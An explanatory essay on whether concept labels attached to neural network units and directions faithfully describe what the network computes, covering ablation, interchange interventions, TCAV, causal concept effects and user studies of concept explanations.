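# Are human-readable concepts faithful descriptions of what a neural network computes?

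## What would it take for a concept to describe what a network computes?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Training on examples, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers that govern these steps, so engineers can inspect every number in a network and still not know what any of them is for. One attempted remedy is a concept explanation, in which a researcher picks some part of the network and says that it stands for something people already know, such as snow, a tree or the past tense. A *concept* here is any category or property that people can recognise and name, and a *concept label* is the word, phrase or sentence that the researcher attaches to the part.

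The practice of labeling parts of a network with human-readable concepts is about as old as modern neural networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites 1986 work by Geoffrey Hinton showing that a network's neurons can come to encode interpretable features. Recent methods extract millions of candidate parts from a single language model, and other language models write the labels. Checking whether the labels are true is harder than it looks, partly because one label can mean several different things.

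A neural network is made up of *layers*. Each layer takes the list of numbers that the previous layer produced, multiplies them by weights, adds up the products, usually applies a nonlinear function (such as one that turns negative numbers into zero), and passes on a new list. A *unit* is a part of the network that produces a single number for each input, called its *activation*. A layer's activation is the whole list of numbers it produces.

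A *direction* is a weighted combination of a layer's units. Suppose a layer has three units with activations 2, 0 and 5, and the direction's weights are 0.6, 0 and 0.8. The direction's activation is 0.6 × 2 + 0 × 0 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.2, and a researcher can label and test that number as if it came from one neuron. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) therefore defines a unit as anything that assigns one number to each input. Directions matter because many single neurons respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to people.

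### Pixels or concepts

The more familiar kind of explanation uses *input features*, the raw pieces of the input. Suppose a classifier labels a picture "ski slope". A program calculates how much the label's score would change if each pixel changed slightly, and colors the influential pixels red. The resulting heat map, or saliency map, might highlight the lower half of the picture.

Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* that a saliency map is not yet a complete explanation. The viewer completes it, usually without noticing, by thinking "the network used the snow". But the highlighted area is also white, smooth and covered in tracks, and the map doesn't show which of these mattered. A map can also mislead by looking meaningful when it hardly depends on the network. Zhang and colleagues describe work showing that an ordinary edge detector,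 which has nothing to do with the network, produces masks that look much like saliency maps. One way to check is to replace the network's weights with random noise and draw the map again. If the map hardly changes, it doesn't reflect what the network learned.

A concept explanation puts into words the interpretation that a heat map leaves to its viewer. Zhang and colleagues sort explanations into four types, in increasing order of explanatory power: similar examples, credit to input features, *hidden semantics*, and logical rules. Hidden semantics explanations interpret the units or layers between input and output. One such method, Network Dissection, matches units in image classifiers with labeled regions of photographs.

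Zhang and colleagues liken the approach to the "grandmother cell" hypothesis in neuroscience. A grandmother cell, or gnostic cell, would fire only for one very specific thing, such as your grandmother. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recount how neuroscientists first proposed gnostic cells and face cells to explain how the brain represents objects, then turned to information that many cells carry jointly. In the prefrontal cortex, for example, researchers could still tell what task an animal was doing after they excluded the individually selective neurons. Lesion and stimulation studies confirmed that face-selective neurons take part in face perception, but left open what those neurons compute. Hu and colleagues think research on artificial networks has been repeating this history.

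### Faithful and plausible

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two qualities of explanations that researchers on language systems had often treated as one. An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces people and *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. As an example of the danger, they describe a judge who receives a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false account of how the program produced the forecast.

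Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful, since anybody who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Asking people to rate explanations therefore measures only plausibility. Checking whether explanations improve people's work doesn't establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although every highlight misreports what the model relied on. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats this practical benefit as a separate quality, utility, alongside faithfulness and plausibility. The argument is strong against judging explanations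 by eye, but it doesn't count against experiments on the network, which a concept label needs.

Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no matter. An explanation simplifies, so it loses information, and a critic who searches long enough will find an input where the explanation and the model disagree. They would rather ask for which models and tasks, or for which regions of the input, an explanation is faithful enough to use, though they leave the exact measure to others. This approach suits concept labels well, since "snow" could describe a unit decently in mountain scenes but poorly in coastal ones. Still, calling a label "mostly faithful" means little until someone specifies what it is supposed to describe faithfully.

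### Three claims in one label

Someone who writes "snow" beside a unit may mean any of the following:

1. The response claim: the unit responds to snow.
2. The dependence claim: the network's output depends on the unit.
3. The content claim: the output depends on the unit because the unit carries information about snow.

Researchers test the response claim by *observation*. They run the network, without altering it, on a *probe dataset*, a set of inputs annotated with concepts, and compare the activations with the annotations. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) sets an "all and only" standard, under which the unit should activate on every input that fits the label and on no others.

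People tend to check whether the concept is present when the neuron activates, but not whether the neuron activates when the concept is present. Oikarinen and colleagues say that showing people only the strongly activating inputs is perhaps the most common way to check a label. In their toy example, a neuron is tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and activates only on the three pets. The label "animal" fits every picture that activates the neuron, so it gets a perfect score on this check, even though half the animals leave the neuron inactive. The label "dog" has the opposite fault, because every dog activates the neuron but so does the cat.

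Good observation shows that information is *encoded*, meaning that someone can read it from the activations. When the information is spread over many units, researchers usually train a probe, which *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes as a second classifier that predicts some property from the network's internal activations. Information is *used* only if the output depends on it, and networks can encode information without using it. The experiments in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), run partly on made-up strings of letters, suggest that networks incidentally encode properties they don't need for the task. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a starker case. In one setting, a probe on a language model's final layer recovered the right answer on 73.9% of the trials where the model had just given a wrong one, 37 times the rate of chance.

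Harding proposed in 2023 that a system represents a property only if it uses information about that property for the task at hand. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this definition ties each claim about representation to one task, which makes the claim less general. The terms "encoded" and "used" express the distinction at issue without settling what "represent" should mean.

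For the dependence claim the researcher has to interfere. *Ablation* sets a unit's activation to zero, or to another fixed value, lets the rest of the network run as normal and records what changes in the output. With a direction, one subtracts its share from the layer. In the three-unit example that means taking 5.2 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) away from (2, 0, 5), which leaves (−1.12, 0, 0.84), and the direction's activation is now exactly zero. (The sum is this simple because the squares of the weights add up to 1.)

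*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) notes that setting a component to zero can cause damage unrelated to any concept, because later parts of the network may rely on the component's usual value as a sort of constant. Replacing it with its average value over many inputs is safer. Barez and colleagues warn that unchanged performance after a component is removed doesn't prove that the network makes no use of the information, because it may hold copies elsewhere. Hu and colleagues add that later components can partly compensate for a missing one, by an amount that varies from input to input.

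The content claim is the hardest to support, and it accounts for most of the interest in concept labels. Hu and colleagues make a related distinction between causal relevance and causal role, using an example from zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one brain region immediately disrupts the bird's song, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing had disrupted downstream regions, so the immediate effect was weak evidence of what the silenced region itself did.

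The test that bears most directly on content is the *interchange intervention*. The researcher runs the network on one input, notes the unit's activation, and puts that value in place of the unit's own during a run on a second input. If the label is right, the output should change as the label predicts. A swap between two inputs that agree about the concept should leave the output alone. (Causal abstraction extends this kind of test from single labels to whole diagrams of how concepts interact.)

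*Steering*, a related but less precise test, involves adding some amount of a direction to the activations and seeing whether the output moves towards the concept. Barez and colleagues accept successful steering as evidence of causal influence, but not as an account of the mechanism, because the added direction may affect several features at once or work through an unintended pathway. Successful steering supports the dependence claim but is only weak evidence for the content claim.

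Some researchers hold back a label until they have this evidence. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) reports a pattern inside a language model that predicts whether the model will treat a sentence as coherent. The paper declines to name the pattern after a concept such as "impossibility" until someone shows that it generalises to new rule systems and helps cause the model's judgement.

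### A unit called "snow"

In an invented example, a classifier names the scene in a photograph, and the twenty photographs that most strongly activate one of its units all show ski resorts. Someone labels the unit "snow". The probe dataset has 100 snowy photographs and 100 of white beaches, and the unit is active on 90 of the snowy photographs and 60 of the beach photographs.

The label does well on "all", since the unit activates for 90% of the snow photographs. It does badly on "only", since just 90 of the 150 photographs that activate the unit contain snow. Seeing the unit active therefore raises the probability of snow only from 50% to 60%. The response claim is false as stated, but a weaker version is true, because the unit activates more often for snow than for sand.

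One fair way to compare labels is to divide the number of photographs that both fit the label and activate the unit by the number that do at least one of the two. "Snow" scores 90/160, or 0.56. "Pale ground" fits all 200 photographs and scores higher, at 150/200, or 0.75. But the label "photograph" also fits all 200 and gets the same score, which is a sign that the probe dataset is too narrow. If we add 200 pictures of forests and streets, of which 5 activate the unit, the scores become 0.55 for "snow", 0.73 for "pale ground" and 0.39 for "photograph".

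Ablating the unit changes 4 of the original 200 answers, compared with 3 for a random unit from the same layer. The dependence claim therefore fails on these photographs. The content claim fails too, because an output that hardly depends on a unit can't depend on it for any particular reason. The classifier may still use snow, since other units may carry the same information. Testing this would require ablating them together.

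If ablation had instead changed 70 answers, the dependence claim would hold, but the content claim would still be doubtful. Suppose the unit's activation is 0 on a photograph of a bare hillside, and we replace it with the value 8 from a ski slope. The answer changes from "hill" to "ski slope", as the label predicts. But suppose the unit's activation also happens to be 8 on a photograph of a white beach. The later layers receive the same number, so the answer is again "ski slope", although neither picture contains snow. Steering would not have exposed this problem, because raising the unit's activation by hand turns hills into ski slopes whichever label is right.

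"Pale ground" would pass both swaps, but other concepts would still fit the results. Davies and Khakzar observe that when removing either of two properties has the same effect on a model's behaviour, the experiment can't show which one the model relies on. A researcher whose probe dataset contains no fog or white walls can't know whether the ground matters at all.

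## Do people prefer high-level concepts, and does the preference help them understand?

People often reason with concepts, so an explanation made of concepts should suit them better than one made of pixels. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) loosely describes concepts as groupings of similar examples. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) treats an interpretation as a function from the network's space, whose axes are pixels and activations, to a human space, whose axes are concepts. Kim and colleagues accept that this function may fail for some of the network's states and will never cover every concept people have.

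*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) sums up a common complaint about heat maps, which is that they show which parts of an image a model uses but not what it detects there. Kim and colleagues add that each map covers only one picture. If a cat's ears are bright in one map and dim in another, the viewer can't tell how much ears matter for classifying cats in general.

For these reasons, people will probably find concepts easier to read, but they may not understand the network any better. Researchers have often measured how easy concepts are to read while hoping to learn whether they improve understanding.

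### An experiment with half missing

Kim and colleagues ran an early user study in the paper that introduced TCAV, a method that scores how sensitive a classifier's answer is to a chosen concept. They trained image classifiers on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a caption written into the picture. In one training set the caption always named the right class, and in others random words replaced some or all of the captions. A network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both. The researchers tested each network on pictures without captions to find out which it used. If its accuracy stayed high, it had been relying on the picture.

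Fifty workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then looked at heat maps from two of the networks, one trained with correct captions and one with random ones. Each worker saw maps from only one network, four pictures at a time, and rated how important the picture and the caption each were and how confident they felt. Workers correctly identified the more important of the two only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were highly confident in their wrong answers about as often as in their right ones. The study used two kinds of heat map, and whenever one kind gave the right impression, the other didn't.

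This is a poor result for heat maps, but it doesn't support concept explanations, because no participant saw one. Kim and colleagues found that the TCAV scores agreed closely with the networks' accuracy on uncaptioned pictures, but that comparison involved no users.

Yeh and colleagues give a different account in their review, writing that users with TCAV scores were "almost always able" to identify what the model depended on. They cite the 2017 paper for this, but that paper reports no such test. Been Kim is an author of both papers, so the claim may rest on an unpublished experiment. The review also misreports 52% of judgements as 52% of users.

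Running the missing half of the experiment would probably have produced an impressive number that didn't mean much. People given one score for "picture" and another for "caption" only need to see which is higher. Their answers would be right exactly when the scores were right, so the experiment would mostly measure whether people can compare two numbers.

### Concepts take work to read

Real concept explanations are rarely as short as two bars. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows one for a photograph that a classifier labeled "bedroom". It has 37 terms, starting with +4.2 for a bed, −1.5 for a coffee table and +1.3 for sky, and ending with −0.1 for a flower. The reader is supposed to add up the numbers for everything in the picture, do the same for the other classes, and expect the model to choose the class with the highest total.

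To test whether people can do this, Ramaswamy and colleagues gave 125 Mechanical Turk workers explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, or ten example images for each class. Workers with concepts ticked the ones they could see in a new picture, and the web page calculated a total for each of four classes. The last column below gives the accuracy of the class with the highest total.

| Explanation | Median time per picture | Concepts present that people spotted | Model's answer predicted correctly |
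|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 seconds | (no such task) | 60.0% |

Guessing among four classes would give 25% accuracy, so every group learned something. But concepts raised accuracy by at most five percentage points over examples, with standard deviations of 22 to 30 points between people, and workers took longer when using them. The workers also had an easier task than real users would, because Ramaswamy and colleagues showed only pictures for which the explanation, filled in with the correct concepts, gave the model's actual answer. Someone who identified every concept correctly would have scored 100%. More than a third of the predictions were wrong only because people misjudged what was in the pictures.

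The workers then saw how often explanations of different lengths matched the model's answer, and chose the length they liked best. A third of them chose 16 concepts, 28% chose 8, 21% chose 32, and only 6% chose 64. Some wrote that they put correctness first, while others thought the extra concepts added too little to be worth reading. This is a sensible way to choose an explanation, but readers may knowingly accept some errors in the explanations they prefer.

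### Choosing an explanation and learning from it

Evidence is mixed on whether people prefer concepts to other explanations. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite earlier research in which people preferred concepts to heat maps and examples because concepts resembled their own reasoning. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reviews several such studies, only some of which favored concepts.

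*Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) found one of the clearest preferences for concepts, in explanations of game-playing agents. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, for instance, a user might ask why the agent jumped over a skull when it could have walked left. The concept explanation is that moving left requires there to be no skull on the left. The alternative explanation gave only the action that failed and the state in which it failed. Of 20 graduate students, 19 found the concept explanation more useful. When the question was why a plan cost too much, 16 of 20 preferred concepts to a list of each step's cost.

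These samples are small, and the alternatives were weak and didn't include heat maps or sets of pixels. The students chose between an answer that gave a reason and a shorter one that mostly restated the problem. They rated the winning explanations as only moderately complete, at 3.47 and 3.21 out of 5 on average.

A second experiment by Sreedharan and colleagues did compare concepts with heat maps, and it measured what people could do afterwards. Players had to solve a version of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, in which the box wouldn't move until they had turned on a switch. After an impossible move, 23 players read which condition they had failed to meet, while 25 saw a heat map that highlighted the switch. The first group finished in 44 seconds on average and the second in 134. The heat map showed players where the problem was but not what it was, and that made a large practical difference.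 But the players were learning the rules of a puzzle, and the experiment didn't test whether they understood how an agent chose its moves.

A more direct test is whether people can predict a model's output from an explanation. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) tested this with a text classifier. With the paper's own concept explanations, people were right 98.3% of the time on beer reviews and 86.7% on news articles, compared with 83.3% and 78.3% with an older concept method. Both methods beat having no explanation. This is the best evidence here that concepts can help people anticipate a model, although the test is easy to pass if the listed concepts give the answer away. A reader who sees that the classifier found "pleasant aroma" in a beer review can guess its output without knowing how the classifier works.

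Bad explanations can also do harm. In an experiment in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), people studied five examples of an image classifier's decisions and then predicted its output on seven new ones. One group trained with heat maps that mark whatever is visually striking in a picture, regardless of the classifier. This group predicted less accurately than people who trained without explanations. So explanations don't help merely by making people pay closer attention.

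The user study by Elisha and colleagues tests the narrower question of whether people can recognise a concept from one picture to the next. Fifty-eight people looked at a picture with one concept highlighted and picked the matching concept from five candidates. They chose correctly 72% of the time with the ConEx method, compared with 58% and 34% for two older methods. These scores don't show whether the network uses the concepts, because people could do just as well with a concept it never used.

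### Concepts as a second opinion

Several of the larger studies use a *concept bottleneck model*, a network that first estimates a fixed set of named concepts and then computes its answer from those estimates alone. Concepts should therefore be more likely to help people with these models than with others. Whether each estimate means what its name says is still an open question.

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested this on 705 people. Some sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure" and "reply request". Others told two species of sparrow apart by features such as a white throat or a striped chest. Each person judged ten items, eight of which the model got right. Some people worked alone, some saw the model's answer, some saw the answer with its six concepts, and some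 could also switch the concepts on and off and watch the answer change.

On the emails, people working alone were right 76% of the time. Seeing the model's answer raised this to 81%, and adding concepts raised it to 83%, whether or not people could change them. The increase from 81% to 83% is within the noise. On the sparrows, people were right 73% of the time alone, 79% with the model's answer, and 82% and 83% in the two groups that also saw concepts. Only the groups with concepts did reliably better than people working alone, but they didn't do reliably better than people who saw just the model's answer.

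The concepts may also have helped people notice the model's mistakes. On emails that the model got wrong, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, and people who saw only the answer were right 55% of the time. This difference only just reached statistical significance, and it didn't recur with the sparrows. People could find faulty concepts when the concepts were easy to check. In the sparrow task, they changed 33% of the wrong values and 5% of the right ones. The email concepts were vaguer, and people changed 22% of the wrong values and 9% of the right ones.

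About a third of the people who could change the concepts never did. Excluding them raises the sparrow group to 86%, which does beat the answer alone. Bogani and colleagues admit that the people who tried the controls may have been more motivated, but they doubt that this explains the whole difference, because the same exclusion made no difference with the emails. The email result supports their doubt a little, but motivation might help only when the concepts are easy to see, as they were on the birds.

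Trust in the model didn't rise. In both studies, people who had changed concepts were less likely than those who saw only the answer to agree that the system could outperform a novice. This doesn't necessarily count against the explanations, because the model was wrong on a fifth of the items, and someone who had seen it fail to detect a plainly striped chest had good reason to trust it less.

Furby and colleagues found signs of the opposite danger, that people trust the model too much. They had 104 people, in eight groups of 13, play blackjack with advice from a model, and they had 12 people with expertise in dermatology diagnose skin conditions. Concept explanations made the blackjack players both more accurate and more likely to agree with the model. With the more accurate model, for example, players' accuracy rose from 84.6% without explanations to 91.0% with them. Players who adjusted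 the concepts agreed with the model still more often, but their accuracy didn't reliably improve, which Furby and colleagues read as a sign of this excessive trust.

The dermatologists showed a different pattern. They agreed with the model 82% of the time on pictures where they didn't adjust any concepts, although it was right on only 70% of the pictures in the study. On pictures where they did adjust concepts, they agreed with its first answer 66% of the time. Furby and colleagues conclude that adjusting concepts brings doctors' trust closer to the level the model's accuracy warrants. Another possible explanation is that the doctors adjusted concepts on the pictures where they already disagreed with the model.

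The blackjack players also rated the quality of the explanations in a questionnaire scored from 0 to 1. The group with concepts and the accurate model gave the highest rating, 0.78. A group with the same model and no explanations gave 0.74. Each player had seen only one version and had nothing to compare it with, but the two scores are so close that it is hard to treat such ratings as a measure of understanding.

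### Two meanings of "high-level"

The premise that people think in high-level concepts is also ambiguous, because "high-level" can mean that an explanation uses familiar categories or that it leaves out detail. The two often go together, since the word "striped" may stand in for thousands of activations. But "a small bird with a white throat, a striped chest and a warm-colored eyebrow" is familiar and detailed, while "cluster 7 was active" leaves out detail and still means nothing to most people.

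Experiments on everyday explanations suggest that people don't generally prefer less detail. Psychologists gave people a newspaper-style report of a landslide and asked them to rate explanations of why it happened. One explanation mentioned a steep slope and sparse vegetation. Another gave the slope as 37 degrees and the vegetation cover as 13%, and a third added irrelevant facts such as the color of the soil. The first, most abstract explanation got the lowest ratings. The irrelevant facts did not lower the ratings, even though the same people judged those facts to have almost nothing to do with the landslide.

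The preference for precision reversed when the precise term didn't make the cause clear. People preferred "a highly flammable material" to "ethyl chloride" as an explanation for a warehouse fire. Across twelve such stories, the abstract explanations averaged 82.5 on a scale from poor to excellent, and the precise ones averaged 68.2.

Like "ethyl chloride", an activation of 5.2 is exact but gives most readers no idea why anything happened. The evidence therefore supports explaining with concepts, meaning familiar categories that convey a cause. It gives little support to the idea that people want the simplest possible explanation. The students in Bridging the Gap passed over the shorter answer, and most workers in Ramaswamy and colleagues' study wanted at least eight concepts when they could have had four.

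People also prefer explanations that include lower-level science, even when it explains nothing. In *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor had 259 people rate explanations of findings from six sciences. Half of the participants read explanations that included material from the next lower-level science. For example, an explanation of why male lizards bob their heads at rivals included a sentence about testosterone. Experts had confirmed that the added material had no explanatory value, and the two versions were nearly equal in length. On a scale from −3 to 3, the explanations with the added material still averaged 1.26, compared with 1.04 for those without it.

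The effect is small compared with the gap between the ratings of good explanations (1.76) and bad ones (0.53), so people could still tell them apart. But the effect was larger for bad explanations. Among the online workers in the study, adding lower-level material raised the ratings of bad explanations from 0.52 to 0.99, and those of good ones only from 1.71 to 1.80. Social science was an exception, where adding psychology lowered the ratings. People also don't want to go all the way down to physics. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* (Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor, 2018) asked 82 people which methods would help to investigate various findings, and they mostly chose methods from the same science or the one just below it.

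None of these experiments tested explanations of neural networks. If the results carry over, a sentence like "neuron 381 detects snow" would appeal to people both because it uses a familiar category and because it refers to part of the network's mechanism. Weisberg and colleagues also cite research in which people preferred explanations that gave the phenomenon an empty label. This is a concern for methods that label neurons, because naming a neuron may feel like explaining it.

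Preferences are still useful for choosing among explanations that have already passed tests on the network. If a list of 8 concepts and a list of 32 are both faithful enough for some purpose, the people who will read them should decide which is more usable. But their preferences can't establish whether an explanation is faithful. The unit in the earlier example responds to any pale ground, yet a reader who sees only the labels "snow" and "pale ground" will probably choose "snow", whatever the unit does, because it sounds more specific.

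## What can be learned when people choose the concepts in advance?

A researcher who wants to know whether a classifier recognises zebras by their stripes can look for "striped" inside the network, instead of picking a unit and trying to name it. An engineer can also build a network that has to estimate "striped" and other named concepts before it answers. In both cases, training determines the values the network computes for each concept, so someone still has to check that those values match the name a person chose.

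### A direction for "striped"

TCAV, the method that Kim and colleagues introduced alongside their study of heat maps, works on an already trained network. The name is short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, and the method has five steps:

1. Collect photographs of striped things, and a second set of random photographs.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations of one layer.
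3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. It draws a flat boundary between them, and the concept direction, v, is the arrow of length 1 that stands at right angles to this boundary and points to the striped side.
4. Take a photograph of a zebra and calculate whether the network's zebra score would rise or fall if the layer's activation moved slightly along v.
5. Do the same for every zebra photograph, and report the share for which the score would rise.

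Write f(x) for the layer's activation on a photograph x, and h for the calculation by which the later layers turn that activation into a zebra score. The sensitivity in step 4 is a directional derivative:

S(x) = limit, as ε shrinks to 0, of [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

The gradient, ∇h, lists how fast the zebra score changes with each unit in the layer. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photographs for which S(x) is above zero.

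In an invented example, a layer has two units, v is (0.6, 0.8), and there are five zebra photographs.

| Photograph | Gradient | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0 |
| B | (1, −0.5) | 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2 |
| C | (−1, 0.5) | −0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.2 |
| D | (0, 3) | 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 |
| E | (1, 1) | 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4 |

Four of the five sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. Photograph B counts as much as D, although B's sensitivity is one twelfth of D's.

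Any two sets of photographs will produce a direction, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random photographs each time. They keep the concept only if a t-test shows that its average score differs from 0.5, the score they expect from a meaningless direction. In one layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, "dotted" scored high for zebras but failed the test.

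The test detects directions that come out differently each time, but not a direction that consistently represents the wrong thing. If every striped object in the collection happened to be a piece of clothing, all 500 directions would partly represent clothing. Something similar happened when Kim and colleagues used a direction for "CEO" to sort pictures of stripes. The top three were pinstripes, presumably because CEOs often wear suits.

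TCAV has still turned up useful leads. With only 30 photographs per concept, it ranked "arms" as the most important of the concepts tested for the class "dumbbell". This fits earlier work in which a network generated a picture of a dumbbell with an arm attached. Kim and colleagues also examined a model that grades diabetic eye disease and often mistook mild cases for moderate ones. TCAV gave a fairly high score for the mild grade to a type of aneurysm that is a sign of the moderate grade. A doctor who saw this said she would like to tell the model to give the aneurysm less weight for the mild grade.

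The strongest evidence that the scores can be right comes from the caption experiment, because the researchers could estimate how much each network relied on pictures or captions without using the scores. They trained four networks with different proportions of random captions. They made one direction from pictures of each class and another from captions with the surrounding pixels shuffled. For cabs, all four networks stayed accurate on pictures without captions, and the picture concept scored high in each. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the training captions became less reliable, and the score for the picture concept rose too.

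This is a good result, but the test was easy. Accuracy without captions shows whether the network can classify the picture alone, but a network that can do this may still use the caption when there is one. Captions and cucumbers also look nothing alike, so a linear classifier can easily find separate directions for them. It is harder to find separate directions for "striped" and "four-legged animal on grass".

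### Sensitivity is not use

A high TCAV score shows that a small push along a concept's direction would raise the class score on most pictures, but not that the network relies on the concept to reach its answer. Two more invented networks illustrate the difference. In both, the activation along the "striped" direction is 8 on every zebra photograph.

- The first network adds 0.001 times this activation to its zebra score. Every sensitivity is positive, so the TCAV score is a perfect 1. But removing the stripes entirely would lower the zebra score by only 0.008.
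- The second network adds the activation or the number 3, whichever is smaller. A slightly stripier zebra makes no difference, so the TCAV score is 0. Removing the stripes would lower the zebra score by 3.

Perfect TCAV scores are also less impressive when they come from the last layer before the answer. Most classifiers compute each class score from that layer as a weighted sum, so that score's gradient is the same for every picture, and the TCAV score for any direction can only be 0 or 1.

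TCAV is in effect steering by a tiny amount. Like steering, it is weak evidence for the content claim, and it supports the dependence claim only for activations close to the ones the network already had.

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, object that a model's sensitivity to a concept doesn't show whether the concept is necessary or sufficient for its answer. They instead erase concepts from the activations, searching for the smallest sets that preserve the answer when every other listed concept is erased, and the smallest sets whose removal changes it. For some correctly classified pictures of ships, "harbour" alone was enough to preserve the answer, which is more worrying than the model merely being sensitive to harbours. The method relies on erasing concepts without affecting others, but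 the researchers acknowledge that erasing one can alter the strength of others. To limit the computation needed, they also assume that restoring an erased concept never turns the model away from its original answer, which they support with experiments but don't prove.

### Concepts that occur together

Suppose that photographs of bicycles usually have cars in them too. A classifier might recognise bicycles without paying any attention to cars, and yet many explanation methods would list "car" as a reason for the answer "bicycle". Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, use this example to argue that explanations should measure what happens when someone edits the cars out. Been Kim, the first author of the TCAV paper, is also an author of this one. They define the causal effect of a concept C on a classifier f as

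CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

where E is an average over images I. The notation do(C = 1) means putting the concept into the image and leaving everything else alone, which is different from picking out images that already contain it. If street photographs with cars get an average bicycle score of 0.7 and those without get 0.2, the difference is 0.5. But if adding or removing cars in the same photographs moves the score by only 0.01, the causal effect is 0.01.

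Goyal and colleagues tested TCAV on pictures of a single red or green bar, which a network had to classify as horizontal or vertical. In one training set, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. The network still learned to ignore color, and gave the same answer when the researchers recolored a bar. The causal effect of color was therefore zero, but color's TCAV score was 1.0. When they trained a network on a set with colors balanced across the two classes, TCAV correctly gave color no importance.

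They suggest that TCAV gave a misleading result because of the correlation. A likely reason is that most green bars in the biased set are vertical, so a direction that separates green from red also points partly towards "vertical", which the network does use. This is easy to fix with colored bars, by collecting equal numbers of green bars in each position, but nobody knows everything that would need to be balanced in photographs.

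The causal effect is hard to measure in practice because it requires editing the concept without changing anything else. To find the effect of "male" on a classifier for doctors, you would have to replace every man with a woman in the same clothes and pose. Goyal and colleagues approximate this with a generative model that produces an image from a class, a concept and a random code. They generate pairs of images, changing only the concept, and compare the classifier's outputs. But the generative model learns from the same photographs as the classifier, so it may add a car whenever someone requests a bicycle. Goyal and colleagues expect their method to reduce the problem but not remove it. Some concepts can't be changed independently, since an image can't gain "night" and keep "noon".

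Even a perfect edit to the input would show only that stripes affect the classifier's answer. The network might still have no single direction for stripes, so measuring the causal effect is a good way to check which concepts matter but can't test whether a direction has been labeled correctly.

### The photographs behind a concept

A TCAV direction also depends on which photographs of the concept the researcher used. Ramaswamy and colleagues measured this dependence by explaining one scene classifier with two standard probe datasets, ADE20k and Pascal. For each of 32 concepts, they computed a direction from each dataset. Directions from both datasets detected the concepts well. In pairs of photographs where only one contained the concept, that photograph had the higher activation along the direction 92% of the time on average with ADE20k and 88% with Pascal.

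The two directions for the same concept still had almost nothing to do with each other. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was below 0.1 on average. It was 0.27 for "ceiling" and slightly negative for "rock". Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect differences in what the datasets contain. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal's photographs and 0.5% of ADE20k's. In a layer with hundreds of units, many directions can separate the same photographs, and the linear classifier is free to use whatever tends to accompany the concept in its dataset. So it is misleading to speak of *the* direction for "rock" in a network. (They compared the directions rather than the final TCAV scores, which might agree more.)

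Weighted lists of concepts, like the ones in Ramaswamy and colleagues' user study, also changed with the probe dataset. With ADE20k, the top concepts for "hockey arena" included a grandstand, a goal and an ice rink. With Pascal, they were "plaything" and "road". The Pascal explanation for "corn field" included a tire and a dog. Labels for single units changed too, and 60 of 123 neurons got very different names. The researchers recommend probe photographs that resemble the model's training photographs, but admit that few labeled datasets exist.

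They also noticed that an explanation such as "it's a bathroom because there is a bathtub" relies on bathtubs being easier to recognise than bathrooms. To test this, they trained linear classifiers to find each concept from the features of a standard image network, and scored them with a measure of precision adjusted for how rare each concept is. The median concept scored 7.6%, and the median scene class scored 37.5%. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, and all five concepts that explained it scored lower, from 39.9% for "toilet" to 9.6% for "screen door". The gap was wider for bird species, where the median concept scored 2.3% and the median species scored 65.9%.

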